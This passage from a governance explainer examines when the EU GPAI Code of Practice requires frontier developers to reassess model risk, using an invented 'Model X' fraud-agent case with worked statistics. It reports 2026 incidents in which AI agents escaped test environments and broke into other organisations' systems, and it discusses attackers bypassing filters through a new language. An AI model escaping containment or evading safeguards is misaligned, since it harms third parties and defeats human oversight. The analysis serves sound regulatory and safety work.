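- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
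- Other developments, such as better evaluation methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Model X's regional launch fits the third example. If the university group had discovered that its harness was faulty after the developer filed a report, the discovery would fit the fifth.

| What has happened | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes a model and will offer the changed version | Finish the update and the full assessment behind it before release |
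| There is any other ground for an update | Finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it |
| There is no known ground, but the model is among the company's most capable on the market | Update at least every six months |
| The company has approved an update internally | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

A reassessment doesn't have to repeat work that is still appropriate. The updated report must carry a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report changed.

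A company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. The first condition concerns only the model. Attackers might have found a new way round the filters in the meantime, and the company would have to notice this itself and treat it as a reason to update.

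The rule on deliberate changes also may not cover offering the same model, with the same filters, in a new country, because this changes the model's use but may not count as a change to the model. If it doesn't, the company could launch first and update its report within a "reasonable" time afterwards. It could then sell Model X in the new country before anyone had recorded that the filters let through three times as many attacks in the new language.

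The five-day notice begins when the company approves the update under its own procedures, so the Code sets no maximum time between learning of a problem and giving the AI Office the revised assessment. Its rules on serious incidents are stricter, requiring a company to send an initial report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office may therefore hear about an attack long before it learns how the attack changed the risk estimate.

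### Models that count as similarly safe

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than an already assessed "safe reference model". The reference model must either have reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment and have a report on file with the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

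The new model then qualifies for a given risk if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, within a "negligible margin of error". If the model qualifies, the company can skip outside evaluations. If the reference model later stops being a valid reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

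If two models each score about 50% on separate sets of tasks, each set must contain about 5,000 tasks to reduce the standard error of the gap between their scores to a negligible one percentage point. Using the same tasks for both models reduces the number needed, but 100 tasks would still be too few.

Small increases could also add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. After five successive models, each two points better than the last, the newest would be ten points above the original reference. Requiring a full assessment of newer reference models should limit this. A careful company would also compare every new model with the last one that outsiders had tested.

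The regional edition of Model X wouldn't qualify because its safeguards are known to be weaker in the new language, even though the model is the same.

### The meaning of "materially"

Most of the Code's grounds for an update depend on the word "materially", which its glossary doesn't define. Suppose the share of attacks that pass a model's filters rises from 5% to 6%. One company might call that immaterial because the change is a single percentage point, while another might treat a 20% increase in successful attacks as material. The Code states that companies should interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This favours an update in doubtful cases but doesn't settle which changes are material.

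One workable definition is that a change is material if it could alter the decision. For Model X, that means it could push the estimate above 700 victims. But this definition would miss large changes far below the limit. If an estimate rose from 50 victims to 300, the product could stay on sale, but the developer would clearly have misunderstood something. Treating any doubling of the estimate as material would cover such cases. A company that publishes its definition in advance can't adjust it to suit a particular launch.

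Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that this is part of a wider problem. The AI Office enforces rules that leave companies partly to decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when testing can stop. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

She also claims that nothing requires companies to disclose that such choices were decisions. That seems too strong for signatories of the Code, because Measure 7.2 requires them to describe how they decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can ask to see. Her criticism applies better to disclosure to the public, who may get only a summary.

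### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the Code, which states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

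The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler also reports that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could bring in evidence that a company's own monitoring missed.

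In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. A company that keeps a good changelog could answer the last question quickly. The Commission received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings soon, though possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

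The case may also show whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The Code is broader on this point, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout development. If a developer waited until the Act applied to reassess its risk estimate, the harm would already have happened.

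### Companies' own rules

Developers' policies have used both numerical triggers and judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

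The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied more on judgement. It covered any significant change in deployment conditions that made the existing reports on a model no longer reasonably applicable. That wording would probably cover Model X's regional launch, which a trigger based on computing power would miss.

Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on one should check its date. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that in July OpenAI explained how its safety work lines up with the Code. For developers without a policy, METR (2025) has published an example framework with sample wording to copy.

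California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has separate rules for model changes and policy changes. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If a large developer materially modifies its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Selling an unchanged model in a new region under an unchanged framework would probably trigger neither duty.

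In 2026, break-ins by Anthropic's models triggered a reassessment, and the company raised its misalignment rating about two weeks after disclosing them. But in its scheduled risk report in February, the company missed the failed biological filters because it left an assumption unchecked and didn't consider the platforms where the filters were off.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A safety case makes such gaps easier to find. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to prepare safety cases.

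Many safety cases go out of date because engineers write them once, for approval. To keep one current, the analyst links each claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which that evidence applies. When a condition changes, the analyst marks every claim that depends on it as unsupported until someone rechecks the claim.

| Claim about Model X (invented) | Evidence | What puts the claim in doubt |
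|---|---|---|
| About 5% of fraud attempts pass the safeguards | Attacks on the product in the original language | A new language, filter version or jailbreak method |
| The agent completes about 56% of fraud tasks | Four evaluations with the safeguards off | A new model version, tool, language or token budget, or a better harness |
| About 2% of completed frauds find a victim | Bank and police records in the original market | A new country, or a change in payment checks |
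| The filters run on every platform | Daily test messages and logs from each platform | A platform that is missing from the logs |

The last row could have caught Anthropic's problem, because comparing a list of platforms with the logs would have shown that some were missing.

The links also help when evidence turns out to be wrong. If the harness fault at the university group had also affected the developer's tests, the analyst could have looked up which claims relied on that harness instead of rereading the whole assessment.

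This method can't flag an assumption that nobody wrote down. It also takes work to maintain, because a real system may need hundreds of claims and most changes will affect several. A developer with little time should start with the claims about the most uncertain factors.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance, which is useful for products that change often. Manufacturers normally need a new review before they make a significant change. Since the law changed in December 2022, they can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what result counts as acceptable, and it assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application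 if it follows the plan.

A plan for Model X might allow a launch in a new language without a full reassessment if native speakers attack the product and the results give 95% confidence that less than 6.25% of attacks succeed. With 200 attacks, that would allow at most six successes. The regional test had 30 successes, so the launch would have needed a full reassessment.

The number of attacks matters as much as the limit. If the filters were as good in the new language as in the original, with a true pass rate of 5%, they would meet this standard only about 12% of the time. With 2,000 attacks and the same confidence requirement, they would meet it about 75% of the time. A plan with too few tests will block most safe changes, and the company will be tempted to loosen the limit rather than pay for more testing.

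The approach suits predictable changes, such as new languages, filter updates and larger token budgets. It is less suitable for a general-purpose model than for a device that reads X-rays, because users find new purposes for the model and attackers adapt to its safeguards. It works best when someone other than the developer approves the plan, as the FDA does, because a company that approves its own plan can write it to allow every change it wants.

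### Fixed triggers or judgement

One argument against fixed triggers is that they take up safety staff's time even when nothing has changed. Much of a report due every six months, for example, will repeat the last one. Fixed triggers can also be set off by chance. Suppose the developer of Model X reopens its regional estimate whenever it receives 22 or more fraud reports in a quarter. If the forecast of 540 victims and the 10% detection rate are both right, this will happen in about 2% of quarters. If the number of victims doubles, the chance of reopening the estimate in the first full quarter is about 86%. Lowering the trigger to 18 reports would raise that chance to 97%, but false alarms would rise to 14% of quarters.

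People can also game a numerical limit. A product team can split a large change into several small ones, or a developer can divide its customers into markets that each stay below the limit. A developer can also repeat a test until its system passes. Filters with a true pass rate of exactly 6.25% would pass the 200-attack test about 3% of the time, but a developer that ran the test ten times and reported the best result would pass about 27% of the time.

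The main problem with relying on judgement is that it works only if someone is paying attention and willing to speak up. An estimate can go out of date without anyone deciding to ignore a change. If the number of victims doubled while the detection rate fell by half, the developer of Model X would receive the same number of reports as before, and a manager using common sense would conclude that all was well. Judgement also comes under the most pressure when reassessment would be most expensive. In July 2026, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed clauses that let a company accept more risk because a competitor has released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

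It is probably best to open a review whenever a fixed trigger fires, then use judgement to decide how thorough it should be. A false alarm would then take an afternoon to handle instead of requiring a full reassessment. Anyone with evidence, including an outside evaluator, should be able to open a review even if no trigger has fired. If the developer decides that a trigger doesn't matter, it should record the reason and who decided. The Code comes fairly close to this, since it combines a six-month deadline with open-ended grounds for reassessment and lets companies reuse evidence that still applies. Its main weakness is that the company alone makes the initial decision about whether a change is material.

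### The record for Model X's regional launch

A change record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision. It should name the person who owns the risk and someone else who checks it. Measure 8.1 of the Code similarly gives risk ownership to executives who run research or products, and monitoring to an executive who doesn't. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these rules, includes a detailed checklist for this measure.

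The names of roles, dates and decisions below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry for Model X (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version and date | 2.0, 1 April 2026; replaces 1.0 |
| What changed | New region and language; same model version, tools and token budget |
| Evidence kept | For the original market only: four capability evaluations, filter tests, and bank and police records |
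| Evidence retested | For the new region: 30 of 200 attacks passed the filters; the agent completed 45% of fraud tasks; local records suggest that 4% of completed frauds find a victim |
| Old estimate | 560 victims and $560,000 a year (range 110 to 2,800 victims) |
| New estimate | A further 540 victims and $162,000 a year in the new region, so 1,100 victims in total |
| Dissenting evaluations | The outside evaluator's 44%, which nobody has explained; the university's first score of 30%, from a harness that lost context |
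| Untested | Whether language caused the fall from 56% to 45%, since no team ran the same tasks in both languages |
| Decision | Launch now, with stronger filters by 13 May |
| Owner and checker | Head of product; chief risk officer, who dissented |
| Next trigger | 22 or more reports from the region in a quarter; an estimate above 700 victims in either market; one in eight fraud attempts in the original market using the new language; any new tool or language; otherwise 1 October 2026 |

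The one-in-eight trigger exists because fraudsters in the original market can switch to the new language, where the filters are weaker. If they used it for an eighth of their attempts, the average pass rate in the original market would rise from 5% to 6.25%, and the estimate would rise to 700.

The chief risk officer objected on two grounds. First, waiting six weeks for the stronger filters would have spared about 40 people, if the filters cut the pass rate to 5%. Second, the developer had applied its limit of 2,000 victims to each market separately. The two markets together had 1,100 expected victims. If the errors in the two estimates move together, the chance of exceeding 2,000 in total is about 23%, well above the 10% the developer had said it would accept. The second objection is hard to answer, because dividing the victims between two markets doesn't reduce the harm. A record without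 a field for dissent would have shown only that both markets met the limit.

On 1 July, the developer counts 30 reports from the region and opens version 2.1. Bank records suggest that the developer detects 15% of victims, not 10%, which gives an estimate of 790 victims a year and also crosses the second trigger. Only eight of the reports concern frauds after the new filters arrived. Those eight alone give an estimate of about 440 victims a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 770, if the detection rate hasn't changed. The developer keeps the product on sale, orders a new measurement of the detection rate by the end of July, and leaves version 2.0 on file with its original forecast of 540.
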